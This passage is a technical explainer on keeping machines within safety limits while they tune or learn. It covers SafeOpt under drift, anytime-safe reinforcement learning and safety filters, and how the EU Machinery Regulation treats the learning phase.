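Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a simulated function, using a model whose length scale was three times too long. With exact safety measurements and a target violation rate of α = 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target throughout. SafeOpt, which is meant to have no violations, had a violation rate above 30% for a considerable part of the search. With a correct model and a high enough norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached 83% of the optimum, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with α = 10%.

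A guarantee that caps the share of violations suits limits like the race car's 10% wheel slip, which was occasionally exceeded without visible harm. For a drone that one crash would destroy, even two violations in 20 trials are too many. Like a budget that only counts failures, the guarantee does not account for how severe each violation is.

### When the machine changes

All these certificates can also fail when a machine changes after the measurements. On the axis drive, GoOSE broke its limits only when König and colleagues withheld information about changes in load or friction.

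Results can vary even when the machine does not change. Wind and dirt on the track made the race car's results differ from lap to lap at the same θ. A Gaussian process treats such differences as measurement noise, which averages out. Suppose a car's peak sideways error is 0.95 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres from lap to lap, and the limit is 1 metre. After 25 laps, the model estimates the average to within about 0.01 metres. Its upper bound with β = 3 is 0.98 metres, so it certifies the setting, although each further lap has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit.

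Wischnewski and his colleagues solved this by lowering the algorithm's limit by p × σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation from lap to lap and p depends on the permitted risk. With p = 3, the limit in the example falls to 0.85 metres. This works if σ_R is known and stays the same.

When a machine changes lastingly, for example through wear, the model must give old measurements less weight. TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt for changing systems, therefore includes time in its kernel, as König and colleagues did for increasing friction. Suppose that in the original seven-speed example, β = 2 and the correlation between a measurement and the present value falls by 0.1% per trial. At setting 5, where the vibration is 9, the upper bound starts at 9 and passes the limit of 10 after eight trials. At setting 1, where the vibration is 2, a single measurement certifies the setting as safe for about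 410 trials.

Certificates near the limit therefore expire first, and these often belong to the best settings. To keep using setting 5, the search has to retest it at least every eight trials or recertify it from slower settings. The user also has to know how fast the machine may change, because if it changes faster than the kernel allows for, the intervals are too narrow, just as they are when the norm is set too low.

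Another approach is to discard old data only when there is evidence that the machine has changed. After each trial, the algorithm compares the measurement with its prediction and resets if the difference exceeds a threshold. These event-triggered resets require no assumption about how fast the machine changes, but the threshold must be chosen carefully. If the algorithm resets whenever a measurement is more than two standard deviations from its prediction, an unchanged machine will cause about 46 false alarms in 1,000 trials. A threshold of three standard deviations reduces this to about three, but misses smaller changes.

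The trial that reveals a change in the machine is still certified as safe using data from before the change. Suppose wear raises the vibration by 2 at every setting. If the next trial is at setting 5, the vibration is 11, and the change is detected only when the limit is exceeded. At setting 3, the vibration is 8 instead of 6, which reveals the same change safely. Regular checks at a setting well within the limit can therefore give early warning, if the change affects all settings in a similar way. After a reset, the search returns to its safe seed, so the engineer has to be sure that the seed is still safe on the worn machine.

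The race car had no such warning within a lap. In simulation, the algorithm adapted well to a car whose brakes were miscalibrated by 30%. Over ten runs of 50 laps, the median θ was 0.90, compared with 0.94 for the normal car. But the fault was present from the start and did not change. Wischnewski points out that the algorithm could not respond to rain in the middle of a lap. If the car barely got through the first corner, it would also continue at the same θ to the end of the lap, whereas a human driver would slow down.

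For a later controller, he developed a faster method that measures errors continuously and adjusts the assumed uncertainty to cover 90% of them. Over 40 simulated laps, the estimated uncertainty fell from 11.5% to 9% as the controller learned, and the lap time fell from 77.8 to 76.5 seconds. But even with 100 measurements a second, a reliable estimate can take 30 to 60 seconds, and a sudden loss of grip could cause damage well before then.

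### What an engineer can check, and when

Before anyone relies on the final setting, an engineer can run it many more times, with a safety driver on board or behind a protective screen, and choose another if it fails. As with parts in series production, 299 independent runs without a violation rule out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes only that the test runs resemble later use, and it involves no kernel, norm or slope.

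Anytime safety cannot be tested this way, because the claim has to be true before the first risky trial. The record of a finished search shows whether its trials were safe, but by then the machine has already taken the risk. To establish by testing alone that a search procedure has at most a 1% risk of any violation, an engineer would need 299 complete searches without one. With 20 trials each, that is 5,980 trials, any of which could damage the machine. The searches would also have to be run on the same kind of machine, since the risk in Fiedler and colleagues' test differed so much from one function to another.

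Simulation makes it practical to run this many searches. If 10,000 simulated searches produce no violation, as with LoSBO, the risk of a violation for that simulated function is almost certainly below 0.1%. Applying this result to the real machine again assumes that the machine behaves like the simulated function.

Engineers can sometimes discover a wrong assumption before it does harm. On the machine with vibrations of 2, 6 and 11, a trial at setting 2 would have been safe, and its result of 6 would have exceeded both the model's bound of 4.9 with β = 2 and the limit of 5 allowed by a slope of 3. Either discrepancy would have been a warning before the machine ran setting 3. This is a reason to take smaller steps at first than the certificates allow. But a result within the bounds at setting 2 would not have proved the assumption right for setting 3, where the certificate was needed.

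As with the saw-blade straightener, the engineer has to retest a final setting as the machine wears. If the search continues, the engineer has to assume in advance how the machine will change.

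## Reinforcement learning: keeping every intermediate policy safe

Most of the searches described so far tuned a handful of numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy, the rule by which a machine selects its actions, such as how hard a car brakes at a given speed and distance from a wall. A policy can have hundreds to millions of parameters. The algorithm runs the current policy for some episodes (single runs of the task), records the rewards and costs, changes the parameters slightly and runs the new policy, often repeating this thousands of times. The machine has to run every intermediate policy, as it had to run every trial setting in the earlier searches.

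*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for respecting limits that apply at every moment. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. The paper divides these methods into those for safety after convergence, which require only the final policy to respect the limits (output-only safety), and those for safety during training, which require every policy along the way to do so (anytime safety).

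Methods that are safe only after convergence need fewer assumptions and can explore unsafe states, which often helps them find better policies. Zhao and colleagues consider them suitable where an untrained policy's actions are unlikely to do harm. Methods that are safe during training need more prior knowledge. Some rely on a region that the engineer already knows to be safe and correct the policy whenever it would leave that region. Others start from one safe policy and enlarge the safe region as data come in, much as SafeOpt does. One such method from 2017 improved a neural network's control of a simulated pendulum without letting it fall.

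### A price that rises after the violation

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost times a fixed number. If that number is too small, the final policy breaks the limit, and if it is too large, the policy becomes needlessly cautious. Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the number during training. Let R(θ) be the expected reward of the policy with parameters θ, G(θ) its expected cost and c the limit. The algorithm changes θ to increase

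R(θ) − λ(G(θ) − c),

and after each round it updates the multiplier λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(G(θ) − c)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall while it is below.

Suppose a policy has just one parameter, a robot's speed v. The expected reward is 10v − v²/2, and the expected cost is v, with a limit of 6. The best speed within the limit is 6, though it would be 10 without it. In each round the algorithm adds half of 10 − v − λ, the slope of the penalised reward, to v, and half of v − 6 to the penalty weight λ.

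| Round | Cost (limit 6) | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

In round 3 the cost is already 8, but the price is still zero because no earlier violation has raised it. By round 8 the price has overshot its correct value of 4, so the robot slows down more than it needs to. The price then falls too far, and the cost exceeds the limit again from round 15 to round 19, this time by at most 0.5. The swings shrink and the speed settles at 6. The final policy is the best safe one, but ten of the first 20 policies exceeded the limit.

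Starting λ at its correct value, 4, does not help. The cost of the first policies is so far below the limit that λ drops to 1, and the cost then climbs to 8.25.

Several recent papers try to reduce these swings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to the multiplier's delayed response and adds a penalty that acts immediately and grows with the square of the violation. In the example, a penalty of half the square of the excess would remove the swings and lower the peak from 9 to 8, but the cost would still reach 8 in round 3 and then approach the limit from above. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the multiplier with a more elaborate controller, so far only in simulation. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*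 (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) presents a method that rewards the policy for staying within the limit before it reaches the limit. This should prevent some violations, but an incentive can still be too weak.

Wang and Fazlyab (2025) point out in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* that, in optimisation generally, penalty and augmented Lagrangian methods deliberately relax the constraints, so they cannot guarantee that intermediate steps satisfy them.

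### Updates that stay within the limit

RL-SGF, the interruptible algorithm that Mestres and colleagues published in 2025, does not wait for a violation. It restricts each update according to how much margin is left. Let V = G(θ) − c, which is negative for a safe policy. One round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes.
2. Estimate V and the gradients ∇R and ∇G, which describe how the expected reward and cost would change with each parameter. If certain actions tended to precede high costs, for example, making them more likely would raise the expected cost.
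3. Find the change Δ that maximises ∇R·Δ − |Δ|²/(2h), subject to αhV + ∇G·Δ + |Δ|²/(2h) ≤ 0.
4. Check whether N was large enough for the required confidence. If not, run more episodes and repeat the calculation. Otherwise, move to the policy with parameters θ + Δ.

The numbers h and α limit the size of the step and the share of the margin it may use. Step 3 has a closed-form solution, so it takes little computation.

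We assume for now that the estimates are exact and that the gradient of the cost changes by at most 1/h per unit of distance. The new value of V is then at most V + ∇G·Δ + |Δ|²/(2h). The condition in step 3 keeps this bound at or below (1 − αh)V. If V ≤ 0 and αh < 1, the new value is therefore also at most zero, so the next policy is safe.

Wang and Fazlyab use a circular safe region to illustrate why the squared term is essential. Without the term, an algorithm at the edge of the circle may choose a direction that runs along the edge, and any straight step in that direction leaves the circle. The squared term tilts the direction inwards.

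With h = 0.5 and α = 1, the first update in the speed example must satisfy −2 + Δ + Δ² ≤ 0, so the speed can rise by at most 1. The successive costs are 2, 3, 3.8, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.4, approaching the limit of 6 from below. Mestres and colleagues show that each update is equivalent to a Lagrangian step whose multiplier and step size are recalculated from the current estimates. In the first update, the multiplier is already 2, although no policy has broken the limit.

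### How many episodes are enough

Real estimates contain noise, so the algorithm needs to know how large an error it can tolerate. If V is negative, the next policy is safe as long as the errors in V and in ∇G are both at most

M = [ (1 − αh)|V| + ½(1/h − L)|Δ|² ] / (1 + |Δ|),

where L is the most that the gradient of the cost can change per unit of distance. In the example L is zero, and M is 1.5 in the first update. If the true cost were 1.5 higher than estimated and its slope 1.5 steeper, the next policy would land exactly on the limit.

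The next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if N exceeds both

2σ² ln(1/δ) / M² and 2ks² ln(k/δ) / M².

Here k is the number of parameters, σ bounds the total cost of an episode, and s bounds the noise in the gradient estimates. As the cost approaches the limit, M shrinks and the algorithm needs more episodes. At a cost of 5.4 in the example, M is 0.31, and the update takes about 24 times as many episodes as the first one.

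The 2δ risk covers a single update. A second paper, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), adds up the risks over all updates. With one limit and H updates, all the policies are safe with probability at least 1 − 2Hδ. To keep the total risk over 1,500 updates at 1%, δ has to be one in 300,000. Because N depends on the logarithm of δ, the cost estimate needs only about 2.4 times as many episodes as for a 1% risk per update.

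### The navigation experiment

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF in simulation on a task where a vehicle had to reach a target without hitting five obstacles. In one version the vehicle was a point that could move in any direction, and in the other it was a wheeled robot that had to steer. They compared RL-SGF with a Lagrangian method and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older algorithm that is also designed to keep every update within the limit but relies on approximations in practice. They averaged the results over five runs.

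| Method | Point: final reward | Point: safe policies | Robot: final reward | Robot: safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, starting price 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Lagrangian, starting price 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

Both Lagrangian versions spent a substantial part of training outside the limit and ended with lower rewards than RL-SGF. RL-SGF was only slightly safer than CPO. For the moving point, RL-SGF produced about three unsafe policies in 7,500 updates and CPO about nine. RL-SGF's clearer advantage over CPO is the reward it achieved with the robot. The robot's training began with a random policy that was usually unsafe, so some violations at the start were unavoidable.

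In the task with the point, each update used 100 episodes. With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe, and none were unsafe with 400. Mestres and colleagues take this as a sign that the theoretical number of episodes is higher than necessary, at least for this task.

Even 100 episodes per update add up to 150,000 over the whole training. The off-policy version in the second paper needs fewer new episodes because it reuses those from earlier policies. It weights each old episode by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions, compared with the policy that produced the episode. These weights can vary wildly because each is a product over all the steps of an episode. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the earlier one to take each of 50 actions, the weight is about 117.

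In a similar navigation task, the off-policy version learned no faster than the original until Mestres and colleagues restricted the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then needed clearly fewer updates and stayed safe throughout. However, restricting the weights biases the estimates. The proof assumes unbiased estimates, so it does not strictly cover the version that worked best.

### Safe policies can have bad episodes

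In these experiments, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit, so a policy that hits an obstacle in one episode in a hundred can pass every check the algorithm makes.

The navigation task had a rather loose limit. The cost per time step was 0.99 in a collision and could be no lower than −0.01 otherwise. The limit was an expected total cost of zero or less, which allows one step in collision per 100 steps on average if we ignore the discount on later steps. An episode had about 50 steps, so a policy could hit an obstacle in up to half its episodes and still count as safe. For the wheeled robot, the lowest possible cost without a collision was −0.05 per step, so the limit set no useful bound on the chance of a collision. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of safe policies, not of episodes without a collision.

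The second paper gives a cost function that turns the limit into a minimum probability of staying safe for a whole episode. But collisions still add up over training, as they do with a small risk per trial. With a 1% chance of collision per episode, 150,000 episodes would include about 1,500 collisions.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for training as a whole. With high probability, the policy in every episode meets the limit on expected cost, and training ends after a finite number of steps with a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. As with SafeOpt, a better policy may lie in a separate safe region. The guarantee covers only each policy's expected cost, so it does not rule out a single episode that exceeds the limit either.

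### Replacing unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out and replaces any unsafe action, often with the closest safe one. The policy can therefore output unsafe actions during training without the machine carrying them out.

The filter has to act before a crash becomes unavoidable. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It can stop in time from any speed up to 10 m/s. At 12 m/s it has not yet hit the wall, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to keep the car within the set of states from which it can always stay safe. It needs a way back to safety from every state it permits, similar to what backup controllers provide when a robot arm is tuned.

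How a filter identifies that set depends on what the engineer knows about the machine. Zhao and colleagues distinguish filters that use the machine's equations, filters that try out each action in a simulator, and filters that rely on a model learned from data. A filter that requires less knowledge can be used on more machines but gives a weaker guarantee.

### Do hard limits make the final policy worse?

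In 2023, Zhao and colleagues warned that safety filters distort the reward signal and make it hard for the policy to improve. If the filter replaces different unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all lead to the same reward, which gives the algorithm no information about which was closest to being useful. Other researchers had found that a policy trained without regard to the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the machine jerks as control switches back and forth between the policy and the filter.

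*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not lower the performance that learning can eventually reach. The proof is for a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if the machine could not stay safe after taking it, and always chooses a replacement that lets the machine stay safe.

A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. It corrects every other policy into a safe one, so none can earn more reward than the best safe policy. The highest reward attainable with the filter is therefore the highest that any safe policy can attain. If learning comes within ε of that optimum, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

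Apart from technical requirements, the proof has these conditions:

- Every training episode starts in a state from which the machine can always stay safe.
- The machine's behavior and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays the same.
- The same filter remains active after training.

The learning algorithm must also be one that converges on ordinary problems without a filter.

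The third condition is the hardest to meet. The filter has to exclude failure completely, so it must handle every disturbance that can occur. It must also not be too cautious. If an engineer assumed the car could brake at only 2.5 m/s², the filter would limit it to about 7 m/s at 10 metres from the wall. Training would still be safe, but it could not reach the fastest safe policy.

The proof and the earlier warning can both be right. Oh and colleagues proved what learning can eventually achieve, but left its speed to future work. Many practical filters are also more restrictive than a perfect one, so they can permanently reduce performance.

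The fourth condition makes the filter part of the final output. As with GoSafeOpt's backup controllers, safe training does not show that the policy is safe without the filter, so an engineer has to certify and install the policy and filter together.

Oh and colleagues also tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal between pillars, and in the other it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, to check whether the car could still come to a stop. The car had no violations with this filter in five runs of each task. The second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or learning without a filter.

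Both filters led to final rewards at least as high as those of the other two methods. On the circle task, training was also fastest with the simulating filter, probably because the car spent less time driving into the wall. This filter needs an accurate simulator at every step, and a real machine may not have one. The researchers trained the fallback policy beforehand in simulation, and the violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy. Oh and colleagues presented the work at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026.

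### A filter learned from data

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called Dyna-SAuR for machines without known equations or a simulator. It learns the filter along with the policy:

1. Train seven neural networks on existing data to predict the machine's next state. Where they disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
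2. Use these networks as a simulator to train a filter that avoids both failures and uncertain states. The filter should also restrict as few actions as possible.
3. Train the policy behind this filter, partly in the learned simulator and partly on the machine.
4. Add the new measurements to the data and repeat. As the uncertain region shrinks, the filter can permit more.

The filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary and replaces any action on the wrong side with the nearest permitted one. For a cart that can push with a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), the filter might require a force of at least 0.5 to keep a pole from falling. If the policy outputs −0.2, the cart applies 0.5. Training also penalizes the policy by the size of the correction, which encourages it to output safe actions itself.

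Eisele and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with ten runs per task. In the first task, a cart had to reach a goal while balancing a pole. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move as fast as possible without falling.

| | Cart with pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Variables describing the state | 4 | 17 |
| Time steps of data needed in advance | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Training failures with Dyna-SAuR | at most one | at least 100 times fewer than the other methods |
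| Final reward compared with other safe methods | highest | about equal to a Lagrangian method |

On the cart, too, the other methods had at least 100 times as many failures. One of them, which used a similar learned model but no safety measures, achieved higher final rewards than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. This gap does not contradict the 2025 proof, because a method without safety measures may benefit from behavior that the limits forbid, and Dyna-SAuR's filter also excludes safe states that the model cannot yet predict well.

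On the walker, the reward hardly improved during training. Eisele and colleagues suspect that the method does not enlarge the region of certainty efficiently when there are many variables.

The need for data collected in advance also weakens the claim that training is safe. For the walker, the researchers collected this data with a partly trained policy that could step forward and balance, replacing every second action with a random one. The failure counts in the comparison begin only after this phase. At 50 time steps a second, collecting 4 million steps would take a real robot about 22 hours, and any falls then would damage it as much as falls during training.

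## The EU Machinery Regulation: a rule that covers the learning phase

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether a limit applied to every trial. From 20 January 2027, European Union law will limit that choice for machines sold or put into service there. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, bars changes to a machine's settings that could lead to hazardous situations, expressly including changes during the learning phase.

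The Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the date as 14 January 2027, which was corrected in July 2023. Many position papers have asked for a delay to the new cybersecurity rules, some of which are in the same section as the learning-phase rule. In April 2026, the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment in July 2026 changed how the Regulation fits with the EU's AI Act but left the application date and the learning-phase wording unchanged.

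### What section 1.2.1 requires

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the health and safety requirements for machine design. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, mentions the learning phase twice. One clause requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and prohibits changing settings or rules where this could lead to hazardous situations. The other requires the control system to prevent such changes.

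The first clause could be read as protecting only the settings of safety functions, such as the distance at which a scanner stops a robot. The second does not mention safety functions, so it seems to cover ordinary settings too, such as a motor gain or a feed rate. Both clauses apply to changes made by the machine or by its operators, so they should apply whether the search runs inside the controller or on a laptop from which an engineer copies each setting by hand.

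Section 1.2.1 contains several related duties:

- The control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it inherently safe.
- Parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this could lead to hazardous situations.
- No moving part, and no piece that the machine is holding, may fall or fly out.
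- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.

The first two apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The others apply to all control systems.

These duties resemble anytime safety, but the legal rule covers fewer limits. Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which normally excludes limits on surface roughness or energy use. For the limits it does cover, the rule also concerns what a change *could* lead to. A record without violations is therefore not enough, since the search may have been able to choose a dangerous setting even if it never did.

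The Regulation also sets no permitted risk δ. The manufacturer has to estimate the probability and severity of an injury. Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective in full, the design must come as close as possible. A small remaining risk therefore does not automatically breach the Regulation, but a manufacturer cannot assume that a δ of 1% is acceptable. If a manufacturer sold 500 machines and each ran one search with a 1% risk of a violation, about five of those searches would break a limit.

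The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably includes the pendulums in earlier sections. It also excludes motor vehicles intended only for competition, such as the race car. A robot arm sold for general use is not obviously excluded just because a laboratory bought it. The regulation covers production machines such as grinders, although dealers may still sell those that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027.

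The Regulation does not define "learning phase". Since it governs machines that are placed on the market or put into service, it is doubtful that the term covers tuning in the manufacturer's own workshop before either has happened. The term much more clearly covers tuning at the customer's site after that point.

### Two tuning runs under the rule

The analysis below applies the regulation's wording to two invented cases. It is not settled law, because the requirements do not apply yet and no court has interpreted them.

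In the first case, a grinding machine at a customer's plant varies its feed rate and cutting speed to lower the cost per part. The manufacturer has shown that the wheel, clamps and guards can withstand every combination in the permitted range, and that no combination can set the oil on fire. The worst result is a burnt or rough workpiece. On this reading, section 1.2.1 allows the search to spoil as many workpieces as the owner is willing to pay for. Constrained Bayesian optimisation would be acceptable, and the owner needs only a good final setting. If a spoiled part could end up in a car, other checks have to catch it, as described in the section on factory trials.

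In the second case, the range also includes speeds at which the clamp might lose its grip and throw the part. The same search may then try a setting that could injure someone, so the rule applies to each trial.

Suppose the permitted movement space of the robot arm in the earlier example ends where the wall was, 50 mm from the arm's planned path. A constrained search might try stiffness setting 4, at which the arm swings out by 62 mm, and then select setting 6 as its result, which keeps the arm within 30 mm. The tuning run would violate the clause on movement space even though the final controller would comply with it.

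The clause on movement space omits the words "could lead to hazardous situations", so the arm might violate the clause even with nobody nearby. A general principle in Annex III makes this slightly less strict, since the requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists under foreseeable conditions of use.

SafeOpt would have stopped at setting 3, which would comply if its assumptions were right. GoSafeOpt is harder to judge because it would deliberately run setting 4 and switch to a backup controller before the arm reached the boundary. The rule could be read as allowing this, on the grounds that the machine as a whole, including the backup, never leaves its permitted space. It could also be read as forbidding the change to setting 4, because a late switch would let the arm out. A manufacturer who relies on the first reading would need very good evidence that the switch works.

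The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to remove the hazard first if possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. For the grinding machine, this means limiting the speed range before relying on a stronger guard. A guard might protect the operator from a thrown part, but section 1.2.1 separately requires that the part not fly out.

When a machine is tuned with a guard open, its hazardous functions may normally run only while somebody keeps operating a control, and only under conditions of reduced risk. An automatic search that runs overnight cannot meet the first requirement, so the manufacturer would have to provide other measures that make the area safe.

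### Evidence that covers every trial

A test of the final controller does not cover the other settings the search could have tried. The Regulation requires the risk assessment to include hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behavior that are foreseeable when the machine is placed on the market. The safety evidence must therefore exist before a customer's machine runs its first trial.

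Testing alone would take hundreds of complete searches (see the section on failed guarantees), so the manufacturer will usually have to argue from limits and assumptions and use tests to support them. An assessor could reasonably ask for the items listed below, although the Regulation does not prescribe them.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No hazardous changes while learning | The permitted range of each setting and proof that the whole range is safe; or the safe seed, the model's assumptions, the total risk and the reasons for believing them |
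| Stay within the task and movement space | A definition of that space, and tests in which engineers deliberately command bad settings and measure how far the machine moves before it stops |
| Correction at all times | Tests of stopping and of returning to a safe setting during a search, including after the learning software has crashed |
| No uncontrolled parameter changes | A check outside the learning software that rejects invalid values, and tests after a loss of power or network connection |
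| No falling or ejected parts | The clamping force needed at the worst permitted setting, with a margin for wear |

A manufacturer can demonstrate safety most simply by limiting the search to a fixed range in which every setting is safe for people. It can test the corners of the range and the worst cases once, and then use any search algorithm. If the range contains dangerous settings and only the algorithm avoids them, the safety case also has to cover the algorithm's assumptions about the kernel, the slope or the norm bound. The assessor then has to judge those assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues found that engineers often cannot derive them from what they know about the machine.

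The regulation also requires records. The control system of a self-evolving machine must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for one year. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Neither requirement clearly covers every trial in a search that only adjusts a feed rate. Without a record of those trials, however, it would be difficult to show later which settings the machine had tried and why they were considered safe.

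One year may also be too short. On a machine that keeps old results, such as the straightener, the certificate for today's setting may depend on a measurement from two years ago. If the manufacturer has deleted that record, nobody can check the certificate.

### When an outside body has to assess the machine

For most machines, manufacturers can assess conformity themselves. Part A of Annex I lists six categories that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. Two of them concern learning:

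- safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behavior that use machine learning to ensure safety functions;
- machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been placed on the market separately.

Both categories cover only systems that are self-evolving, use machine learning and ensure a safety function, meaning one that protects people by removing or reducing a risk. An optimiser that lowers grinding costs behind a fixed speed limiter does not ensure a safety function, so it falls into neither category, but it must still comply with section 1.2.1. A learned filter like the one in Dyna-SAuR would probably fall into them if it kept a robot away from people and continued to learn. GoSafeOpt's backup rule may also fall into them, because its records grow with every run.

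The speed limiter itself may be a "logic unit to ensure safety functions", a category listed in Part B of the annex. The European Commission explained to the expert group that manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, as manufacturers of Part A products always do.

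When a learning system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This leaves the manufacturer to show that the rest of the machine, including its brakes and clamps, responds as the learning system assumes. According to the same sheets, a type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years. If the machine keeps learning during that time, the certificate can sensibly cover only the learning procedure and its limits, as with the saw-blade straightener.

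The Regulation is less clear about models that the manufacturer trains and then freezes. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a system's legal status depends on its capability and not only on when it learns. On that view, freezing the parameters before sale may not be enough to avoid a third-party assessment. This is one company's interpretation, and the Regulation's lists of definitions do not include "self-evolving".

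### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are placed on the market. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A tuning algorithm has such a loop, because it learns from trials that its model selected. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. Neither provision requires every step of the learning to be safe, so the Machinery Regulation is closer to anytime safety than the AI Act is.

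The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act were originally both to apply in full to machines with high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of products, so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

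The additions must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should return in some form. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43, but the Machinery Regulation already has a similar idea, because it defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Learning within a planned range would not count as a substantial modification, which is a further reason to describe that range in the original risk assessment.

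The amendment also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act, and the new machinery requirements will depend on that definition. Under the amendment's recitals, a system intended solely for performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so an optimiser that could make a clamp release a part might still count as a safety component.

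Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves safeguards for workers uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record from which the driver could find out why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, including the learning-phase rule and, for self-evolving systems, the duty to record safety decisions. But the criticism holds on the driver's access to those records, because the law provides for them only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity when an authority asks, which would not give the driver a right to see them.

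### No official explanation of the learning phase yet

As of early December 2026, no published official guidance or draft standard appears to explain the learning-phase clauses. The Commission's expert group approved the first chapters of a guide to the Regulation on 5 November. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, those chapters discuss only points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, on resistance to outside influences and on logs. The learning phase is in point (d) and in a later list. Drafts on AI-supported safety functions exist, but the guide's editorial group has not fully approved them. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

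EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until such standards are available, high-risk AI systems that comply with the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. A draft standard, EN 50742, addresses section 1.2.1, but it covers protecting machines against corruption of their software and data. It could help to show that nobody has tampered with a search, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the search itself cannot choose a dangerous setting.
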